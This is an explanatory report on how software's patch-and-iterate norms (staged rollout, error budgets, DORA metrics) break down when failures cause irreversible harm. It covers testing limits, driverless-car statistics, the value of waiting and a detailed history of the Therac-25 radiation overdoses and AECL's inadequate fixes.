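# How patch-and-iterate software norms handle failures that cause irreversible harm

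## What does it mean to patch and iterate, and why does it suit most software?

Developers who patch and iterate release software before they know all its faults, then release changes, called patches, to fix the faults that use reveals. They release phone apps, websites, office programs and operating systems this way, and they fix security flaws the same way. The practice works well when failures do little harm and people can undo them. But a failure can kill someone before the fix arrives when software runs a radiotherapy machine, an aircraft or a car, or when a person in crisis confides in a chatbot.

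An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could have, and a near miss is an incident that caused no harm. Irreversible harm is harm that no later repair, refund or rollback can undo, such as death or permanent injury. A rollback returns a system to an earlier version after a new one fails. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a defective product under safety law. For software, it can be an update sent over the network, so a recalled car may not need to go to a repair shop.

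### From boxed disks to daily releases

Commercial software once came in a box, and companies shipped a new version about once a year, as the software engineer Glyph recalls in *Safer, Not Later* (2023). Programmers spent the first months of the cycle adding experimental code that often crashed, and the last months testing and repairing it. Glyph retells a story of this going badly on the first version of Microsoft Word for Windows. A programmer who had to write code to calculate the height of a line of text wrote a single instruction that always gave the answer 12, and waited for the bug report. Microsoft's staff later called this way of working "infinite defects methodology". Engineers learned from such projects that a fault costs more to fix the later it is found.

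A different way of working grew up around Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991. The programmer Eric Raymond named the two styles in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which contrasts software that a few experts perfect in isolation with software that a crowd builds in public. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* reports that Torvalds sometimes released a new version of the system's core more than once a day. Most developers, including Raymond, had thought this was bad policy for any large project, since early versions are nearly always buggy and users lose patience. Raymond came to think that the benefits of having many users more than made up for these problems. More users put a program under more kinds of stress, so someone soon hits each fault and someone else sees how to fix it. In Raymond's words, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."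 Frequent release also leaves less to lose when a bad version gets out.

Raymond's evidence for the principle is thin. He reasons that a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed if the principle were false, which is an inference from one success, and adds a smaller project of his own. More important for this report, Torvalds numbered the versions so that users could choose between the last stable one and the newest, riskier one. The people who bore the risk had volunteered for it, and many of them could read the code.

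Commercial developers took up a milder form of the idea. In 2001 a group of them wrote the Manifesto for Agile Software Development. Microsoft's *Agile Values, Principles, and Practices* explains that the manifesto ranks "working software over comprehensive documentation" and responding to change over following a plan. The principles behind the Agile Manifesto call for delivering working software at intervals of a couple of weeks to a couple of months, preferably the shorter.

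The web then removed the interval. A company that runs its software on its own servers delivers the current version whenever a user reloads the page, so it can change the product at any time. This led to continuous deployment, in which each small change goes live as soon as it passes automated tests. In the foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, Gene Kim recalls that little more than a decade earlier a release could involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps, and teams risked one only once a year. By 2015, Kim writes, Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day.

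### What engineers meant by "move fast and break things"

The best-known statement of patch-and-iterate is Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things." Glyph, who has no wish to defend the company, argues that engineers heard an unspoken condition in it, that they must first do the work that makes breakage safe. Outsiders usually take it as a licence for carelessness. The argument for speed assumes that this work has been done. However much a team tests, only users will find certain faults, and merely postponing a release doesn't reveal any. When something breaks, engineers can find the cause more easily if the release contained one change rather than hundreds. And a team that cannot ship a feature quickly cannot ship a fix quickly either. Glyph imagines a shop that bans all changes over the holiday season. On its busiest day, it meets an old fault that appears only with more than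 10,000 simultaneous visitors, and the ban prevents engineers from fixing it.

The word "merely" matters here because, although idle delay finds no faults, a delay spent on testing may find several. Glyph's own rules allow for such delays. An engineer who knows that a change is broken should finish it first, and one who sees a risk and has no defence against it should stop and build the defence. Glyph recommends going ahead only when all that remains is a nervousness that nobody can put into words. Glyph concedes that people in the industry have since used the motto to justify skipping tests and forcing changes past safety checks, and adds a limit: "It is never okay to move fast and harm people."

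### One fault, from release to repair

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a hypothetical fault in an online address book: profile pictures sometimes fail to appear. Suppose a developer's change causes this fault, and the automated tests miss it because no test account has a picture in an old file format.

The team begins with a staged rollout, also called canarying: it releases the change to a small share of users, say 1%, and will widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Google notes that teams argue about how large the first group should be and how long to wait. Monitoring software counts failed requests and alerts the engineer on duty when the new version's count rises above the old version's. The engineer orders a rollback, and the pictures return within minutes. The team can do this before anyone knows what went wrong because the old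 version still works.

Afterwards, the developer can diagnose the fault without hurry, comparing the two versions to find the few lines that mishandle old files. The developer corrects them, adds a test for that case and sends the patch out through the same stages. The team then writes a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes in the system and does not punish individuals. In it, the team asks why the tests had no old files and whether the alert could have come sooner. David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owner of the software company 37signals, writes in *You can always go faster (if you know where to risk it)* (2023) that if managers respond harshly to every small mistake, employees stop taking even the risks they ought to take.

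Most of this sequence limits the harm from faults rather than preventing them. In Increment's *Everything is broken, and it's okay* (2021), Heidi Waterhouse distinguishes risk reduction, which makes a bad event less likely, from harm mitigation, which makes it less severe. Antilock brakes reduce risk, while seatbelts mitigate harm. In software, testing is risk reduction, and staged rollout and rollback are harm mitigation. They work here because the only damage was that 1% of users saw blank squares for a while.

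### Error budgets

Once a team accepts that some failures will reach users, it has to decide how many. Google does this with an error budget, part of what it calls site reliability engineering. Product managers set a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and the downtime this allows is the budget. At 99.9%, that is about 43 minutes a month, the figure a Google speaker gives in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. When failures have used it up, releases stop and the team works on testing and resilience until the service is back within its target.

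The scheme resolves a long-standing conflict. Managers judge developers by how much they ship and operations engineers by how little breaks, so each group has a reason to resist the other. With a shared budget, developers who have nearly used it up ask for more testing themselves, because another failure would stop their launches. Google adds that this works only if the reliability team can actually stop a launch.

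Staged rollout makes the budget last much longer. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, since some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. If the address book had failed completely for its 1% of users for 20 minutes, the loss would have equaled 0.2 minutes of full outage, less than half a percent of the month's budget.

Google argues against aiming for zero failures because each further improvement in reliability costs far more than the one before, sometimes a hundred times more. Users also cannot tell the difference, because their own phones and networks fail more often than the service does. In Google's example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in at most $900, so the improvement is not worth making if it costs more than that. This seems right for advertisements or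 video. The calculation counts only lost revenue, which a company can trade against its costs.

### What teams measure, and what the surveys found

How often a team can release within its downtime budget depends largely on the share of changes that fail and the time it takes to recover from each failure. Suppose a team makes 20 releases a month, 10% of them fail, and each failure causes 15 minutes of downtime. The total is 30 minutes, which is within the 43-minute budget. If the team cuts recovery time to 5 minutes, it can make 60 releases a month with the same failure rate and the same total downtime. This is why teams put so much effort into recovering quickly.

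DORA built its survey around measures of this kind. It now uses five, and the answers from 2025 show how ordinary failure is.

| Measure | What it records | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from finished code to code in use | 24% under a day |
| Deployment frequency | How often the organisation releases | 23% at least daily |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad change | 56% under a day |
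| Change failure rate | Share of changes that degrade service and need a fix | 38% above 16% of changes |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that were unplanned repairs | 47% above 16% of releases |

More than a third of respondents reported that at least one change in six goes wrong. DORA counts recovery time as a measure of speed, not instability.

DORA's central finding is that fast teams are also stable ones. In its early reports, the best performers released far more often than their peers and had lower failure rates. The commentary *DORA 2025 Faster But Are We Any Better* (2025) says this result overturned the belief that "faster means sloppier". In 2025, DORA sorted its respondents into seven groups. Two of them, nearly 40% of the sample, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA called the trade-off between the two a myth.

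That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, which come from surveys in which nearly 5,000 technology professionals estimated their own teams' figures in June and July 2025. The answers are good evidence that speed and stability can go together, but weaker evidence that speed produces stability, since skill and good tests may explain both. Another 15% of respondents belonged to stable teams that released more slowly than most, so teams can also be stable without releasing quickly.

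DORA's 2025 survey found that 90% of respondents used AI at work, and that AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability. A year earlier, it had been associated with slower delivery as well, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that instability had not improved. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise, because under constant pressure to move faster "stability kind of comes second". CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), which uses records of actual software builds, similarly found that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix, though CircleCI sells tools for catching such breakage.

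The volume of code changes has grown a great deal since then. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month, and that the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response. Anthropic, the AI developer, merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to figures quoted in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026).

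### When the failure injures someone

All of these measures treat a failure as an interruption. DORA measures how long it takes to restore service, regardless of what has happened to the user. A change that hides a picture and a change that kills a patient each count as one failed change. In Google's example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. If one of those failures killed someone, it would use up 0.4% of that day's allowance, the same as any other failure. A near miss might not register at all, since a dangerous answer that a user catches need not degrade any service.

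Google's engineers list harm to users among the possible effects of a failure, but settle on unplanned downtime as their measure because the other effects are hard to quantify. They also return to the address book and imagine a worse fault that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In that case they would take the whole service down while they investigate and accept the downtime. A rollback would stop further exposure, but it couldn't undo what the stranger had already seen. They note that for safety-critical systems, the tolerance for failure is usually part of the product's definition from the outset. Waterhouse, writing in Increment, likewise notes that aviation, medical devices and nuclear energy have their own standards.

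Hansson makes the same division with a ladder. Guided missiles and pacemakers are at the top, where safety comes before everything. Next comes software whose failure can lose millions of dollars, then software that can lose data, and finally software that can only cause inconvenience. Hansson thinks most companies belong at the bottom, where excess care wastes time. This is sound advice for those companies, and it explains why Hansson defends Facebook's motto for a young social network. But the ladder helps only developers who know how serious their failures could be. Hansson admits that a change that looked innocuous will sometimes turn out to matter, and his remedy is to clean up afterwards. The judgement is harder for a general-purpose product, because the same failure may be an inconvenience for one user and an emergency for another. AI companies that practise iterative deployment, releasing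 successive models partly to learn from their use, face that problem with every release.

Easy recovery also changes how much failure people will tolerate. DORA found that both performance and instability rose where companies had good internal platforms for building and releasing software. In a corrected passage of its 2025 report, DORA suggests that this is "a form of risk compensation", in which teams can tolerate more failures because the platform makes recovery quick and easy. When the failure is a blank profile picture, this works out well for everyone. In the earlier example, the team that cut its recovery time to 5 minutes then tripled its releases, so its users still had 30 minutes of failure a month. If the service could injure people, they would be in danger for as long as before, and the benefit of quicker recovery would have gone to the company.

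## When does fixing after failure cost too much?

Repairing software after it fails is acceptable when four conditions hold:

- Someone notices each kind of failure quickly.
- A single failure does limited harm, and someone can make it good.
- Few people meet the fault before the fix arrives.
- The fix works, and it reaches every copy in use.

The missing profile pictures met all four, since a rollback restored them within minutes for the 1% of users affected.

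Software that can kill fails the condition about harm, so the other three matter far more, but they often fail too. An error may go unnoticed, because a patient who receives a slightly wrong dose may look no different from one who receives the right dose. A fix may not work. The first fixes to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, did not stop its overdoses. Even a fix that works may be installed late, because a device's owner may put off the update for months.

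### How many people come to harm before the repair

In a simple model, the expected number of harms before a fault is repaired is r × n × t, where r is the chance that one use of the product harms someone, n is the number of uses a day, and t is the number of days it takes to detect and repair the fault.

Suppose one use in 10 million causes harm, people use the product 100 million times a day, and detection and repair take 14 days. The product then harms 10 people a day, or 140 before the fix. Yet it is very reliable by ordinary software standards, since Google's 99.99% target would allow a thousand times as many failures.

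Suppose each fix works with probability p, and each failed fix adds another 14-day cycle. The company then needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected harm becomes r × n × t / p. If p is one half, that means two attempts and 280 people harmed, on average.

Even this model is too favorable to the company, because it assumes that a failed fix leaves the product unchanged, when it can make the product worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that the "potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". They also cite evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of repairs, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The model also assumes that the fix reaches everybody. If 5% of uses still run on unpatched copies, the old fault harms someone every two days, or another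 140 people over 280 days.

A staged rollout puts fewer people at risk, but it also makes a rare fault harder to detect. If a company releases a product to 1% of users, who use it a million times in a day, a rare fault might have a 90% chance of harming nobody that day. The company would then probably widen the release. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one harm, it would have to stay at 1% for 30 days, during which the fault would harm three people on average. Near misses can shorten the wait. If there were 20 for every harm and the company caught them all, it would have the same chance of seeing one within about a day and a half.

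By the same arithmetic, the company faces a dilemma once the fix is ready. If it tries the fix on 1% of users first, it needs 30 days without a failure to be 95% confident that the new version fails less often than the old one. During those 30 days, the old version harms nearly 300 of the other users. If the company sends the fix to everyone at once, it can reach the same confidence in about seven hours, but any new fault in the fix also reaches everyone. A company can avoid this dilemma if it can switch off the dangerous function in the meantime and users can do without it.

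### Why testing alone cannot close the gap

The alternative is to find the fault before release, but this takes an enormous amount of testing when failures are rare. If a product fails with chance r on each use, its chance of getting through N test uses without failing is (1 − r)^N. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires roughly 3/r test uses without a failure.

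To show that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, the company would need 30 million trials without a single failure. Even then, a product just under that rate would harm almost 10 people a day. To show that the product would harm fewer than one person a year on average, the company would need about 110 billion harmless trials, which is as many times as the public would use it in three years of full use.

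Aircraft software has to meet even stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Butler and Finelli found that testing could be practical for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time, but a flight control computer takes in data at least ten times a second.

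Butler and Finelli then asked whether it would help to patch and iterate in the laboratory, repairing faults during the test. They used data from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failing on each input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They extended that trend to the aircraft target and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

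Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each one helps less. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of running. One user would never meet such a fault, but it would appear about 200 times a year if a million copies ran continuously.

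Engineers have also tried redundancy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

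### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Driverless cars show how these limits work outside the laboratory. American drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

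| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers* | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

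*With an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

The software researcher Derek Jones objected to the choice of 100 cars. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the figure of 400 years "just silly". His arithmetic is right, but driving 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 96 deaths to measure the death rate that precisely, and a larger fleet only makes those deaths happen sooner.

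Strigini, who took part in the same exchange, defended the calculation as a check on overconfident claims but accepted that one of its assumptions, that the car and the way people use it stay the same, is normally false. A company that patches its cars every few weeks creates a new version each time, and miles driven in earlier versions count as evidence for the new one only if engineers can show that the change did not matter. Frequent patching therefore weakens the statistical evidence that the cars are safe.

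The robotaxi company Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. A difference this large can be detected without billions of miles, and it is strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than human drivers on those roads. It is weaker evidence about deaths, since Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, which are far more common. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). And Waymo has repeatedly fixed its software, so no single version drove all those miles.

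Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, so it did not have the evidence when deciding whether to start. For that decision, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Littlewood and Strigini would accept that such arguments help, since engineers have better grounds for confidence if a design is simple or differs little from one with a long record. But testing adds little confidence when the reliability target is very high. Engineers who can test software for just a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing only if they were nearly convinced before the test.

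Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. This approach limits the harm from each failure, so nobody has to prove that failures are almost impossible.

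### The value of waiting

If testing leaves the danger uncertain, a company or regulator can still wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, worked out the value of waiting in environmental decisions, such as whether to clear a forest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that a landowner who preserves the forest this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it cannot get it back. If the landowner may soon learn what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, called quasi-option value, even if the landowner has no particular dislike of risk.

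The same reasoning applies to a product that might kill. Suppose a product would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two years, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make releasing it do a net 100 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8 units. This is better than never releasing it, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour release. But if a year of study would reveal whether the flaw exists, the company could wait and release the product only if it is sound, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10, or 9 units. The extra 1 unit from waiting is the quasi-option value.

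The result depends on learning something during the year. If the study could not detect the flaw, the company would lose a year's benefit and then face the same danger. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone clears the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. But if developers are right that some faults appear only in use, waiting will not reveal them.

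Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that delays in order to learn more avoids spending money it could not recover, but allows warming it cannot reverse. The value of waiting is also not always large. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The argument gives decision-makers a reason to count the value of information, but they still have to estimate it.

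### The cost of forbidding trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky argued that no one can meet this demand, because people discover most dangers by trying things. Enforcing it would also cause deaths, because the same product often protects some people and injures others, as a vaccine can. A ban that prevents the injuries also removes the protection, and accident reports don't include the people the product would have saved.

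Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer because they can afford better medicine and sturdier buildings, so rules that slow innovation indirectly cause deaths. He distinguished anticipation, or preventing dangers before they appear, from resilience, or coping with them and learning from them after they do. Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. For most others, he preferred resilience.

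Road deaths show how serious this objection can be. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If driverless cars were 20% safer and did all the driving, they would save about 6,500 lives a year, but proving it with Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars would take five centuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars released early might improve faster and so save more lives overall. It also cautions that a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry altogether.

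Wildavsky's argument assumes that errors are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. He largely accepted this, defending trial and error as a way of running small risks to avoid large ones. The assumption is harder to meet in software, because a company can send the same error to millions of people overnight. The argument also depends on the product saving lives, or at least creating enough wealth to save them indirectly. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a new feature in an entertainment app, where a delay almost certainly won't kill anyone, than for a car that prevents crashes, where it may.

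A small trial can give each side part of what it wants. In the two-year example, if the company released the product to 1% of users in the first year and this revealed the flaw, the expected result would be 8.99 units, almost as good as waiting for the study. Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar for driverless cars, with pilot studies and regulations that the government revises as evidence comes in. But a trial works only if the flaw appears among the 1%, and a rare flaw may not appear for weeks. A trial also puts the risk on particular people, and unlike those who installed Torvalds's newest version of Linux, a pedestrian who steps in front of a test car has not chosen to take that risk.

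## Why did the first fixes to the Therac-25 fail to stop the overdoses?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died from complications of the overdoses. Hospitals had only eleven of the machines. After the second overdose, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repaired the machine and told hospitals it was now far safer, but the Therac-25 overdosed four more patients.

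No government held a formal inquiry. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was pieced together from lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medical device regulator. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. *Fatal Dose*, by the journalist Barbara Wade Rose (1994), reports that AECL called the account inaccurate in places but declined to name an error.

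The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment usually delivers about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The doses below are estimates, and they were delivered to small areas of the body.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
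| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, while also terminally ill with cancer |

### How the machine could burn a patient

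The Therac-25 treated tumors near the skin with a beam of electrons and deeper tumors with X-rays. It made the X-rays by firing electrons at a target, then passed the X-rays through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode's.

A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each mode. In the electron position, magnets spread the weaker beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the target and flattener stood in the path of the stronger beam. A third position, called field light, held only a mirror, which let the operator see where the beam would strike. The main danger was that the stronger beam would come on while the target and flattener were out of its path.

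AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, posed the same danger but had interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state, whatever the software does. AECL and a French partner had based the Therac-20 on a model that hospitals already used without a computer. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of the interlocks with software checks because they cost money and AECL trusted the software. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing routines from older machines and leaving little documentation.

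AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It counted only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. No feasible amount of testing could have supported that number. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant "2,700 hours of use". Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the software failed less than about once every 900 hours.

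### The repair after Hamilton

The first patient, in Marietta, told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers answered that it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate even then. Still told Rose that AECL had phoned to warn that alleging an overdose without proof was libel.

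Seven weeks after the Marietta overdose, the machine in Hamilton paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as operators routinely did after a pause, and the machine paused again. This repeated until the fifth pause, when the machine required a full reset.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, since a single bad switch could make the signal ambiguous. They also found that the turntable's locking pin could extend when the turntable was well out of position. AECL redesigned the signal to stay clear if one switch failed, and changed the software to track the turntable as it moved.

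These were real weaknesses, but AECL had no good evidence that they had caused the accident. Its tests of the switch were inconclusive, and it told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Yet it told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this figure by multiplying the small chance that a switch would fail by the chances that other safeguards would fail too, which would leave out the software.

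In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to go further and make the machine end treatment when it detected a wrong dose rate, so that the operator could not simply press P to resume. It also asked for an independent interlock on the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September. AECL cut the number of permitted retries from five to three but did not install the interlock. In January 1986, the clinic's lawyer reported four more incidents with the turntable and again asked for independent monitoring, but AECL still did not install it.

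By then the machine in Yakima, which AECL had modified in September, had overdosed a patient. Red stripes appeared on the patient's hip. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did not suspect the Therac-25, because AECL had just told them in a letter how safe it was. "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine," the hospital's physicist, David Judd, told Rose. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company answered that no malfunction or operator error could have done the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

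The repair left the cause of the overdoses in place. It also made the next accident harder to recognize, because it gave hospitals a reason to rule out the machine.

### The data-entry fault at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. The operator moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key until the screen displayed "beam ready". The machine fired, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of 202, so the operator pressed P to deliver the rest. The patient was in a shielded room, where the operator could not see or hear them because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam struck again.

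Pressing P was reasonable, given what the operator knew. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, which AECL had intended for its own developers. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and none had seemed to hurt anyone. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The displayed dose was also wrong, because the intense beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors and they registered a huge dose as a tiny one.

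AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they said they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found nothing to support this. The hospital put the machine back into use on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who received a fatal overdose.

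Hager and the operator then retyped the prescription until they could produce the malfunction at will. They found that it appeared only when the operator typed quickly. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained how fast to type.

AECL's description of the code shows why speed mattered:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom line of the screen. The program records that data entry is complete.
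2. One routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator changes the mode to electron and returns to the bottom line. A different routine reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
4. The first routine should notice the change and start again. But the program looks for changes only while a certain marker is on, and it switches the marker off after setting the first magnet instead of the last.
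5. The first routine finishes with the X-ray settings still in place. The program never compares them with the turntable, so the strong beam comes on with no target or flattener in its path.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. The Tyler operator had become faster with practice and so was more likely to trigger it. A tester who typed carefully would never have seen it.

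AECL's patch kept the marker on until the program had set the last magnet. It also made the program check whether the cursor was still on the bottom line. AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts until they had the patch. The FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL had already dealt with "cursor up" problems twice in 1985 and believed it had fixed them, but nobody knows whether those problems were related to the deaths at Tyler.

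### The counter at Yakima

The last known overdose came from a different fault. On January 17, 1987, an operator in Yakima turned the table to the field-light position to check a patient's alignment. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the table into position for X-rays. The screen displayed "beam ready", but the table had not moved.

While the machine prepared for treatment, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero, because zero was supposed to mean that the position was correct. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command at that moment, and the full beam came on with only the mirror in its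 path.

AECL's patch was simple. The program would set the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one to it.

Both patches dealt with real faults, but neither would have prevented the accident that led to the other. The Tyler patch would not have helped at Yakima because nobody there had edited the treatment mode. The Yakima patch would have kept the position check running, but at Tyler the turntable had correctly moved to match the screen and the beam was wrong. The FDA also knew of at least two more dangerous features. Certain editing keys could start the beam, and if a prescribed dose was very low, the program could substitute another value without alerting the operator. An FDA director wrote that past history left open the possibility of "other software glitches that could result in serious injury".

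Ed Miller of the FDA thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. If so, a correct diagnosis in 1985 might have spared both patients at Yakima, though not those at Tyler. Leveson and Turner find Miller's explanation plausible but say that nobody can now establish which errors caused the first three accidents.

The Canadian regulator's requests would also have helped only in part. An interlock on the turntable's position would probably have stopped the last Yakima overdose, but it might have missed the fault at Tyler, where the position matched the mode on the screen. Ending treatment after a dose fault would have spared the first Tyler patient the second beam but not the first. To protect against known and unknown faults, the machine needed something that measured the radiation itself and cut off the beam.

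### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 shows what difference the hardware made. After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in the Therac-20 the university used to train students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that certain unusual ways of editing a prescription caused the problem, and traced it to the error that had killed patients in Texas. The Therac-20 had protective circuits independent of the software that stopped the beam from coming on, so the error injured nobody at the university.

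The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, so comparing them is not a perfect experiment. But it is clear how the Therac-20's interlocks prevented overdoses, and they would have worked even against software errors nobody had found. The interlocks also hid those errors. Fuses had been blowing ever since the university got the machine, and each blown fuse was a near miss, but nobody had traced the problem to the software. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25 without the hardware that had made their faults harmless. Its quality assurance manager did not learn of the reuse until after the accidents.

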